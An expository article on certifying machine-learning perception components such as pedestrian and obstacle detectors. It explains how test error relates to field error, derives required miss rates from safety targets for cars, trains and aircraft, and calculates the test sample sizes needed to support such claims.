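# From test-set error to field error: what certifying a machine-learning system has to assume

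## What a test-set error rate measures and what certification asks for

Machine-learning components, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, learn from labelled examples. Developers then run the finished model on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training, and the share it gets wrong is the test error. A certifier, who has to judge whether the car, train or aircraft is safe enough to use, needs the field error, which is the probability that the model is wrong on an input in service. The field error may be close to the test error or far from it, and the certifier cannot tell which from the test result alone.

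Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) illustrated the problem with a pedestrian detector in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable AI. The paper's contributors worked at Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF, Thales and other companies and institutes. In the example, developers want a detector with a recall of 0.999999 over 1,000,000 samples. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, so this one would miss one in a million. Delseny and colleagues set aside a theoretical bound based on the training data as correct but impractical. They concluded that the developers would still have to assume how close the error on their data is to the error in operation, and wrote that there was "currently no solution" to connecting error rates on a dataset with reality.

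### Test error and field error

Field error has an exact definition. Let f be the model, X an input, Y the correct output for it, and P the distribution of such pairs in use, that is, how often each of them occurs. A loss function L scores every answer according to how wrong it is. Field error is the expected loss:

field error = E[ L(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Statisticians also call this quantity the risk or the generalization error. The simplest loss is the zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, proved that under this loss the generalization error of a yes-or-no classifier is exactly its probability of failure. The proof takes a few lines. The average of a quantity that is 1 in the wrong cases and 0 in the others is just the total probability of the wrong cases. Summing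 over the labels then leaves the inputs alone:

field error = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

Only part of this sum depends on the model. Once a model has stopped learning, it always gives the same answer to the same input, so the set of inputs it gets wrong does not change. How often those inputs occur depends on the roads, the weather and the people. The same detector can therefore have quite different field errors in a city centre and on country lanes.

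Test error is an average over the n examples that the developers happen to have:

test error = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

As Delseny and colleagues note, this average approximates the field error well if the examples are independent draws from P. Pai sets a similar condition. Nobody knows P exactly, so developers estimate the field error from test data, which must come from a representative distribution, one in which conditions appear in the same proportions as in use. Without that condition, the average estimates the error under whatever mix the testers collected. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an example. A classifier gets 85% of dog pictures and 95% of cat pictures right. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and reports 86%. Both figures are correct for the mix tested. Any difference between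 the distribution the test data come from and the distribution of inputs met in use is called distribution shift.

Recall fits into this scheme if the inputs are limited to those that contain a pedestrian. The only possible error is then a miss, and the share of pedestrians missed, the miss rate, is one minus recall. Pai narrows the analysis in the same way for an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs while taxiing. The example claim is thus a measured miss rate of one in a million, and it does not cover false alarms. Delseny and colleagues class a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection, which could make the car brake hard when no one is there, as major, a less severe category.

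In the white paper, Delseny and colleagues use "test error" for the performance in operation and "training error" for the error measured on a dataset, whereas in ordinary machine-learning usage test error is the error measured on held-out examples. Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity, rather than an expected loss as in machine learning.

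A more serious difficulty is that Delseny and colleagues did not define a "sample". It could be an image, a person, or an encounter, meaning one occasion on which the car has to detect a pedestrian. Reliability engineers would call an encounter a demand, and it usually spans many images. The car may have plenty of time to brake if its detector misses a person in one image and finds them in the next, but it may not if the detector misses them in thirty consecutive images. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague until someone specifies what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must find one, and how many consecutive errors it can tolerate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical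 Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor in an automated vehicle and count each of its decisions as one demand, rather than each camera reading behind it. The example claim has no such rule, and a million images cut from video could show far fewer than a million people.

### Why certifiers work with failure rates

Certification means showing, often to a public authority or an independent assessor, that a system meets the safety rules of its field. Aircraft equipment has to satisfy airworthiness regulations, a railway system needs an independent safety assessment, and a new car model must conform to national and international norms, although its individual parts need no certificate. Nobody can show that a complicated machine will never fail, so the rules limit how often it may fail, and the limit tightens as the consequences get worse. In aviation, Pai explains, such a limit is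 a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event, usually per flight hour. A failure that causes passengers some discomfort or slightly reduces the safety margin may have a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. For the loss of a function such as flight control on a large transport aircraft, Delseny and colleagues give a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, along with a rule that no single failure may cause it. Because these limits are rates, an analyst can also start from the limit for the whole aircraft, work down through its design, and allot each component a share.

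An error count on labelled pictures cannot be used in that analysis until someone converts it into an error rate in use, which requires at least an estimate of how many pedestrians the car meets per hour. Some writers use separate words for the two quantities. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing safety-relevant components situation by situation, uses "performance" for metrics such as recall and "reliability" for a probability attached to the component's safety role.

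Until now, most of this arithmetic has left software out. Pai explains that in aviation, engineers give hardware failure-rate targets and give software a required level of development rigour that rises with the severity of a failure. The split is sensible because hardware can break at random, whereas conventional software fails because somebody made a mistake, and a disciplined process finds mistakes. A learned model fits this arrangement badly because no programmer wrote its behaviour as instructions that a reviewer could check against the requirements, and its developers expect some errors to remain however disciplined they were.

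Delseny et al. and Pai both conclude that learned components need numerical targets, but for different reasons. Delseny et al. regard machine-learning models as stochastic by nature and so subject to random errors, much as hardware is. Pai regards the trained model as deterministic and attributes the randomness to the stream of inputs. Pai's account seems better for a model that no longer changes once it is in service. It also explains why the conditions of use matter so much, because the randomness comes from them.

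In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set up the theory for ordinary programs in the same way. Whether an output is correct depends only on the input, and the probability of failure comes from how often each input occurs. They also point out an oddity in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It sets a reliability requirement for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate the corresponding reliability of the software that performs it.

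### Seven assumptions behind the example claim

Statistical testing is the established way to measure the reliability of a finished program. Engineers run the program through many simulated demands, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure per demand. IEC 61508 recommends the method and states five assumptions for systems that rarely have to act. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) list these assumptions and consider how well they hold for nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when a reading such as temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. Engineers tested one such system, for the Sizewell B power station in England, on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands.

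The nuclear setting is favorable for testing. The protection system normally resets after a shutdown, so each run starts from the same state. Testers know the right response in advance, because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. Even so, they run thousands of demands, and if one fails they correct the software and start again from zero. Bishop and Povyakalo were concerned about the remaining assumption, that the mix of incidents in the test matches the mix in operation.

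Two further assumptions are especially important for learned components. The model in the car must be the one the developers tested, and the world must stay as it was during testing. Ladkin and Littlewood found the statistical guidance in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 "sparse and sometimes misleading", and their own stricter conditions for conventional software come close to these two assumptions. They require a constant likelihood of failure and strong assurance that no unnoticed feature of the environment affects the results. The guidance is now being revised. The published edition dates from 2010, and voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the new edition of the standard.

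Here are the standard's five assumptions, followed by the two additions, each with a way that violating it would make the example claim wrong.

1. The distribution of the test data equals the distribution of demands in use. If the test pedestrians were mostly adults in daylight and the car drives mostly at night, the real miss rate could be many times higher.
2. Test runs are independent of one another with respect to the cause of failure. If the million images show the same few thousand people again and again, they are much weaker evidence than a million separate encounters.
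3. The testers detect every failure. If the people who labelled the images overlooked the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector, those misses never entered the count.
4. There are more than 100 tests. A million is ample in total, but if the count should be of encounters in heavy snow, there may be only a handful behind the claim.
5. No test fails. The example claim includes one miss, so a limit calculated for failure-free testing would come out too low.
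6. The model tested is the model deployed. If engineers compress the network afterwards to fit the car's processor, the recall of 0.999999 belongs to a different model.
7. The world stays as it was. If street lighting, clothing or vehicles change, a miss rate that was right at approval may be wrong three years later.

Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in future use to follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded inputs; a similar distribution is not enough. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records do not contain that combination, because nobody thought maintenance was relevant. A new customer's application occasionally produces it, and the software then fails, even though the two sets of inputs agree at every other point. A road vehicle cannot strictly meet this standard. Burton writes that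 for systems as complex as automated driving the input distribution "can never be perfectly characterized", so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes anticipated guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA that treats data as representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. A developer can check this, but the check does not show whether the prescribed distribution resembles real-world inputs.

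Independence is in doubt because driving is continuous, so one moment resembles the next. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption of independent, identically distributed demands "only approximate, at best" even after they restrict it to a stable pattern of use and a narrow set of conditions.

Failures are also harder to detect than in a power station. When the safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad study orders the car to brake, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, so a safe stop does not prove that the braking was necessary. An analyst has to judge whether it was by simulating the alternative from recorded data, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad leave errors in the resulting labels out of their statistical model. A camera image is easier to label than a hypothetical collision, but at a miss rate of one in a million, even very rare labelling errors could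 outnumber the actual misses.

The deployed model can differ from the tested one. Delseny and colleagues list several ways this can happen during implementation, including wrongly represented weights, lower arithmetic precision and too little memory on the target hardware. Updates also change the model, and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) counts updating, by maintenance or by continued learning in service, as a normal part of deployment. Each update produces a model that was not tested on the original million samples, so it needs a new argument that the old result still applies.

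A program's surroundings can affect it in ways that its developers have ruled out. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The program did not need location information, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

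## Turning a safety target into a required miss rate

Delseny and colleagues convert a miss rate into failures per hour using round figures for how often a car has an obstacle to recognize. They suppose one obstacle a minute in a city, so a miss rate of 10⁻³ gives 60 × 10⁻³, or 6 × 10⁻², failures per hour. In the countryside they suppose one obstacle an hour, so the same detector fails 10⁻³ times per hour.

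### From encounters to hours

The conversion is a single multiplication:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate per encounter

For the example claim, this gives 60 × 10⁻⁶ = 6×10⁻⁵ failures per hour in the city, if each of the million samples was a separate encounter and the miss rate in use equals the measured one. At that rate, one car would miss a pedestrian about every 17,000 hours, and a fleet of 100,000 cars in city traffic would miss six pedestrians an hour.

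Published objectives are much lower. For aviation, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour for an aircraft and 10⁻⁹ for each key component. For rail, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, 2023) allow a driverless freight train to overlook an obstacle 10⁻⁷ times per hour. This is the rate for safety integrity level 3 (SIL-3), the second strictest of four levels. They consider it sufficient because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision does.

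Under the automotive standard, ISO 26262, engineers instead rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people can control it, then look up an automotive safety integrity level in a table. For random hardware faults, the strictest level has a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. For software, as Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, the standard requires rigorous development but no estimate of probability. A carmaker therefore has no official figure for missed pedestrians. The nearest comparison is the hardware limit, which the example detector exceeds 6,000-fold in the city.

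Dividing an objective by the encounter rate gives the highest miss rate that a detector may have. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the freight train meets an obstacle, or a spell of degraded sensor data, twice in 24 hours. With the rail objective of 10⁻⁷ per hour applied to all three settings, the results are:

| Setting | Encounters per hour | Failures per hour at a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ | Miss rate needed for 10⁻⁷ failures per hour |
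|---|---|---|---|
| City car | 60 | 6×10⁻⁵ | 1.7×10⁻⁹ |
| Country car | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Freight train | 1/12 | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |

A recall of 0.999999 would thus be just good enough on the freight train, but in the city car the miss rate would be 600 times too high. George Pappas, who chaired a study committee on the subject, compares recall directly with a safety target in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* when he says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, whereas safety-critical systems need errors of 10⁻⁹. The gap is real, but in aviation 10⁻⁹ is a rate per hour, and the number of encounters per hour can widen or narrow the gap by orders of magnitude.

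Both the obstacle rate and the miss rate are uncertain. One obstacle a minute is a guess, and a shopping street on a Saturday would surely have more. For the miss rate, Kaindl and Kramer propose using an upper bound on the true error instead of the measured error, and carrying that bound through the hazard analysis to the tolerable rate for the whole system. This is the cautious choice if a useful bound exists.

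### Which misses cause harm

So far every missed pedestrian has counted as a dangerous failure. Most are not, since many pedestrians stay on the pavement. An analyst can allow for this with one more factor:

required miss rate = safety objective ÷ (encounters per hour × share of misses that lead to harm)

If one missed pedestrian in a hundred would be hit, the city car's required miss rate relaxes from 1.7×10⁻⁹ to 1.7×10⁻⁷. An analyst who has already excluded people on the pavement from the encounter rate cannot count them again here to justify this relaxation.

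The factor depends on distance, path and the time left to brake. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If its detector misses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, it can process more than three seconds of further images before the car must start braking. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, only about a fifth of a second remains. Speed also affects the severity of a collision. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, a 2026 hazard analysis of automated vehicles in a depot, separates driving below 10 mph, where the vehicle stops within 10 metres and an impact is mild, from driving at up to 25 mph, where an impact may be life-threatening. It also separates areas with restricted access from areas where people walk freely.

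Overall recall hides all this because it gives a child in front of the bumper the same weight as an adult far down the pavement. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) therefore proposes measuring performance on subsets of the test data that contain the pedestrians close to the car. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Safety-aware metrics for object detectors in autonomous driving*, argue for metrics that reflect how much an object matters to safety. Si argues in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning* that overlooking a person on the road and overlooking a parking space are both misses, but no single reliability figure suits both functions. For certification, separate miss rates for near and distant pedestrians seem more useful than one weighted score, because an analyst can put a miss rate directly into the formula.

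The required miss rate also depends on what the car does after a miss. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates accidents as a combination of failures in perception and in the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves. In some experiments, the policy's failure rate is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ after a timely detection and 10⁻³ after a perception failure. These rates are assumptions, chosen so that a perception failure never makes the policy less likely to fail. The same experiments treat late detection as harmless, which is optimistic for anyone who appears close to the car, given the braking distances above.

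### From one encounter to twelve images

A detector normally gets several chances during an encounter, so its error per image can be far higher than its error per encounter. Pai calculates how much higher it can be for the aircraft system that detects No Entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew. The pilot also looks for the signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. In an earlier safety assessment of the system, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a hazard, to allot 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. They assumed two signs per flight and halved this to 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which Pai keeps as the objective.

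The detector has 12 images in which to find a sign. A rough calculation with Pai's figures shows how this number follows from the aircraft's motion. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. The detector must recognize signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. At roughly ten images a second, that is enough time for 12 images.

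The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if 7 or more images are misses. Let p be the chance of a miss in one image, and suppose that the images are independent. Any particular sequence with m misses and 12 − m hits then has probability pᵐ(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ. There are C(12, m) = 12!/(m!(12 − m)!) such sequences, one for each way of placing m misses among 12 images. Adding up the cases with too many misses gives the binomial formula

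P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) pᵐ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7 to 12

At p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or 4.7×10⁻⁵. The other terms raise the total to 5.0×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. Pai finds that p ≈ 0.124 just meets the objective and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A detector that misses the sign in one image in ten would therefore be acceptable, although the system may miss only one sign in 5,000.

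The result is sensitive to the confirmation rule. Dmitriev and colleagues had required only 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image, using a Poisson approximation. The binomial formula gives 4×10⁻⁴ for those values, twice Pai's objective. Requiring fewer detections makes missed signs rarer but false alerts more common. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until the analysis also includes false detections in single images.

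### Images that fail together

This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but 12 images taken within about a second are nearly the same picture. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the system detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, so it misses the sign with probability 0.1. This is 500 times the objective, even though the miss rate per image is unchanged.

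Pai admits that the images are a correlated time series and that the condition of independence "is not met", but argues that this does not invalidate the requirements, because they meet the objective by construction and the binomial model is used only to set them. Engineers must then use realistic, correlated data to verify the system against all the requirements, including the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ for the whole taxi operation. Pai also describes random failure as the tolerable worst case, because it lies between a system that is always right and one that is always wrong.

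The part about verification is sound. If engineers test complete approaches and show that the system misses fewer than 2×10⁻⁴ of the signs, correlation no longer matters, because the test already includes its effect. But then the limit of 0.1 per image adds nothing to the evidence, and engineers need many separate approaches to show such a low rate, which a per-image requirement seemed to make unnecessary.

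Meeting the per-image requirement does not guarantee meeting the objective, because the requirement was derived by assuming that misses are independent across images. A detector that finds nine out of ten signs in every image of them, and the tenth in none, would satisfy every per-image requirement but exceed the objective's allowed miss rate 500-fold. A detector that missed exactly 3 images in every approach would have a per-image miss rate of 0.25, well over Pai's limit, yet it would never miss a sign. A per-image miss rate of 0.1 is a reasonable first design target, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the objective.

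Very little correlation is enough to do the damage. Suppose that in a share c of approaches all 12 images have the same outcome, and that in the rest they are independent, with a miss rate of 0.1 per image throughout. Then

P(sign missed) = c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 5×10⁻⁵

This stays below 2×10⁻⁴ only if c is less than about 0.0015, meaning that fewer than about 15 in 10,000 approaches have a shared outcome.

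We can also limit the chance of missing a sign without assuming anything about correlation. Twelve images with a miss rate of p contain 12p misses on average, and missing the sign requires at least 7 misses, so the chance of missing it cannot exceed 12p/7. For p = 0.1 that is 0.17, slightly worse than if the results for all twelve images always agreed. To guarantee the objective this way, the detector would need a miss rate of about 1.2×10⁻⁴ per image, some 850 times stricter than Pai's requirement.

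The same range applies to the pedestrian detector if its million samples were single images. Under Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12, the chance of missing a person would be about 8×10⁻⁴⁰ per encounter if misses were independent, which is not credible for a camera on a road. Without assuming independence, the chance is at most 1.7×10⁻⁶. The developers should use this larger number until they have evidence from whole encounters.

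### What a second channel can contribute

Engineers can also relax a component's target by adding other safeguards. In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) examined one railway and one automotive example and found that models of the time fell far short of the safety objectives. They discussed five remedies: combining different models, monitoring the model while it runs, letting a classifier reject doubtful cases, conformal prediction and temporal redundancy. Conformal prediction uses past errors to attach a reliable level of confidence to each new answer. Temporal redundancy uses data from several moments, as with Pai's 12 images.

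Each of these helps only with misses that it does not share. If a safeguard catches a given share of the detector's misses, the remaining miss rate is

miss rate of the pair = miss rate of the detector × share of its misses that the safeguard also lets through

To reduce the city car's rate from 10⁻⁶ to the required 1.7×10⁻⁹, the safeguard may let through only about one in 600 of the detector's misses. Measuring that share takes a large collection of misses, and the test behind the example claim produced only one. A better detector makes the share harder to measure, because it produces fewer misses on which to test the safeguard.

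Adding a different kind of sensor is the most promising safeguard, because darkness that blinds a camera does not affect radar. Delseny and colleagues list other ways to make two learned components differ, such as using separate training data or different model types, software tools or hardware. Each protects against a particular cause of failure. Separate training data help if one dataset is corrupt, and separate processors help if one breaks. None of these measures proves that the components will fail on different pedestrians, and Delseny and colleagues say that independence is hard to demonstrate. Engineers also tend to choose machine learning for tasks that conventional programs do less well, so a conventional backup may perform worse than the learned component.

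Rejection turns some misses into cautious responses, because the car slows down or asks a person to take over when the model is unsure. This does nothing about confident mistakes, and Delseny and colleagues warn that a network can give a high score to a wrong answer. A detector that has overlooked someone also often reports no object at all, which leaves no doubtful output to reject. Tracking, which follows an object from image to image, can bridge a gap after the first detection, but it cannot follow a person whom the detector never found.

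How well a safeguard catches a model's misses can also change over time. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, 2022) contrasts the established practice of changing safety-critical systems as little as possible with the frequent retraining common in machine learning. A monitor that caught 99% of one version's misses may catch a smaller share of the next version's, even if the new version misses less, because retraining may have removed the misses the monitor was good at catching.

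### Six cameras on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate how much redundancy could, in theory, reduce an obstacle detector's miss rate. Each module in their detector has two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Based on published failure rates, they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, of obstacles.

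With two obstacles or spells of degraded data per day, one module then fails 0.0016 × 2/24 = 1.3×10⁻⁴ times per hour. (The paper prints 6×10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.) That is over a thousand times the objective of 10⁻⁷. So they combine three modules and have the train brake as soon as the modules disagree. An obstacle now escapes only if all three miss it, and the rate falls to

0.0016³ × 2/24 = 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ per hour

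which is about 300 times better than required. Six mediocre detectors seem to make one excellent one.

The calculation allows for almost no shared failures. At this obstacle rate, the objective permits 1.2×10⁻⁶ misses per obstacle. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so if the other five channels also miss just 3 in 100,000 of the obstacles that one channel misses, the whole allowance is used up. Gleirscher and colleagues recognize that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect all the cameras at once. They leave such conditions out of the independence argument because they expect at least one channel to detect the degraded image and stop the train.

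For the remaining cases they propose a statistical test. Both channels process the same images, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test could reveal that two channels work in similar ways, but channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail on a grey object against grey gravel.

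Failures can coincide even when no camera influences another, just because some obstacles are harder to see than others. If a fifth of obstacles are hard, and every channel misses 20% of those and none of the rest, each channel still misses 4% overall. If the six channels also fail independently on any given obstacle, all six miss 0.2 × 0.2⁶ = 1.3×10⁻⁵ of obstacles, about 3,000 times the figure in the Bremen calculation. The hazard rate is then 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is ten times too high.

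Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but not against errors left over from machine learning. They would therefore certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous systems. Their result applies only up to 120 km/h, because they knew of no reliable failure rates for camera detection on faster trains. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) judge in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report from the same project, that driverless freight and metro trains are certifiable but driverless high-speed passenger trains are infeasible for the time being.

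### Newer railway targets

More recent railway work has questioned the target itself. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that published analyses partly disagree, with objectives for automated driving functions ranging from SIL-1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL-3. The safe.trAIn project, which built an example safety case for a driverless regional train, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. At the Bremen obstacle rate, that would mean 8×10⁻⁴ failures per hour, over 8,000 times the Bremen objective. The 1% figure would match that objective only if a train met a dangerous obstacle about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years of continuous running. The two groups would have to agree on what counts as a demand and how often one occurs before arguing about detectors.

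One possible benchmark is the human driver, whom regulators already accept. Thomas and Conrad describe a simple assumption of 10⁻³ human errors per hour, which would still lead to comparatively strict objectives for a perception system. They also cite a 2024 study by Lahneche and colleagues, in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. That finding favours a looser target, but it reflects braking distance as well as detection. Trains need so much distance to stop that an automated system with perfect vision would also hit many of the same obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) reviews finer measures, each with a drawback. Distance at detection does not work for obstacles that appear suddenly, time to arrival depends heavily on speed, and reaction time requires knowing when the obstacle appeared.

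Turning a target for the whole system into a threshold for the model also still requires judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report from the safe.trAIn project that it may be impossible to determine clearly how a particular weakness in the model affects the safety of the train. They recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set the thresholds together. The project could not demonstrate that its detector was reliable in corner cases, the rare and difficult situations in which redundant channels are most likely to fail together.

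## Calculating what the test sample can show

Failures in corner cases are hard to measure because a test of a given size provides only limited evidence about rare events. To calculate how much, suppose first that the example claim comes from an ideal test, in which the million pedestrians come from the conditions of use, each is a separate encounter, the labels are right, and the developers have never used the data before. The detector misses one pedestrian. A certifier wants to know how high the true miss rate could be.

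### One miss in a million

If the true miss rate is p and the test contains n pedestrians, the number of misses follows the same binomial distribution as the misses in Pai's 12 images. The chance of seeing k misses or fewer is

P(at most k misses) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k

The chance of getting no more misses than were observed shrinks as the assumed miss rate p grows. The Clopper-Pearson, or exact binomial, method sets the upper confidence bound at the value of p for which this chance is 5%. If engineers repeated the whole test many times, a bound calculated this way would be at or above the true miss rate in at least 95% of the repeats.

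With no misses, the sum has a single term, and the bound is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.0/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million pedestrians without a miss would show that the miss rate is below 3.0×10⁻⁶.

The example claim includes one miss, which adds a second term. For large n and small p, the equation becomes

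e⁻ⁿᵖ (1 + np) = 0.05, which gives np = 4.74

The upper bound is therefore 4.74×10⁻⁶, nearly five times the measured rate, so a measured recall of 0.999999 supports a claim of about 0.999995. A detector with a true miss rate of 3×10⁻⁶ would do this well or better by chance in one test out of five.

To show a miss rate of 10⁻⁶, the developers need about 3.0 million pedestrians with no miss, or 4.74 million with one. A test that allows no misses is hard to pass. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ has only a 5% chance of getting through 3.0 million pedestrians, and to pass nine times out of ten it would have to be almost 30 times better than the claim. Larger tests that allow a few misses are kinder to good detectors:

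| Misses allowed | Upper bound if the test has 1,000,000 pedestrians | Pedestrians needed to show 10⁻⁶ | True miss rate at which a detector passes that larger test nine times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0×10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 3.5×10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 4.7×10⁻⁶ | 4.7 million | 1.1×10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 7.8×10⁻⁶ | 7.8 million | 2.3×10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1.7×10⁻⁵ | 17 million | 4.1×10⁻⁷ |

The developers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 3.0 million pedestrians and no misses, but extend the test to 4.74 million if they see one miss, to try to pass under the next row. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

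By the rule of three, showing that the systems meet the targets worked out earlier would take 15,000 approaches to a No Entry sign for the taxiing aircraft, 2.5 million obstacles for the freight train and 1.8 billion encounters for the city car, all without a miss. Airports could probably supply the 15,000 approaches, but nobody is going to label 1.8 billion encounters.

### Three bounds, three sample sizes

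Delseny and colleagues arrived at a far larger number because they started from the error on the training data. That error is misleadingly low. Training selects the weights that do well on those particular examples, and a large network can simply memorize many of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with this by proving a bound that holds for every model the training could have selected. It depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family of models can label in every possible way. The white paper gives the margin between training error and field error as

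margin ≤ C₁ √(VC/N) + C₂ √(ln(1/ε)/N)

where N is the number of training examples, ε is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a VC dimension of 10⁵ and C₁ set to 1, the first term alone shrinks to 10⁻⁵ only when N reaches 10⁵/10⁻¹⁰, or 10¹⁵ examples. Even that may be optimistic. The white paper equates the VC dimension of a small network with its number of parameters, 301 in its example. By the same rule, a detector with ten million parameters would need 10¹⁷ examples.

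A fresh test set makes the first term unnecessary. If the developers freeze the model before anyone uses the test data, those data cannot have influenced which model they chose. There is only one model to consider, and it is either right or wrong on each example, so the statistics are the same whether it has three parameters or a billion.

Hoeffding's inequality is the usual bound for this situation. For n independent test examples, it states that

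P(|field error − test error| > margin) ≤ 2e^(−2n × margin²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2 × margin²)

For a margin of 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.05, that is 1.8×10¹⁰ examples. The exact binomial bound needs far fewer if the detector misses nobody:

| Method | Data | Examples needed for a margin of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| VC bound, with a VC dimension of 10⁵ | training set | about 10¹⁵ |
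| Hoeffding's inequality | fresh test set | 1.8×10¹⁰ |
| Exact binomial bound, no misses | fresh test set | 3.0×10⁵ |

Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it holds for any error rate, including one half, where results vary most. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 500 times smaller at a miss rate of one in a million than at one half. The exact method takes this smaller standard error into account and gives a bound of 4.74×10⁻⁶ for the example claim. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4×10⁻³, almost 300 times as large.

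The reduction in sample size depends on misses being rare. If a detector overlooks one pedestrian in ten, developers would need about 3.5 billion pedestrians to measure its miss rate to within ±10⁻⁵, even with binomial methods.

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality for a much easier target, the sign detector's miss rate per image. The margin is 0.012, half the gap between the 0.124 that just meets the safety objective and the required 0.1. With δ set to 10⁻³, this gives

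n ≥ ln(2000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393 independent samples

Pai calls this figure pessimistic and suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one. At a miss rate of 0.1, that would reduce the requirement to about 6,800. The choice of δ is less convincing. Pai picks 10⁻³ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the objective limits how often the system fails in flight, and δ is the chance that the test as a whole gives a misleading result. A certifier could reasonably ask for a smaller or larger δ whatever the objective.

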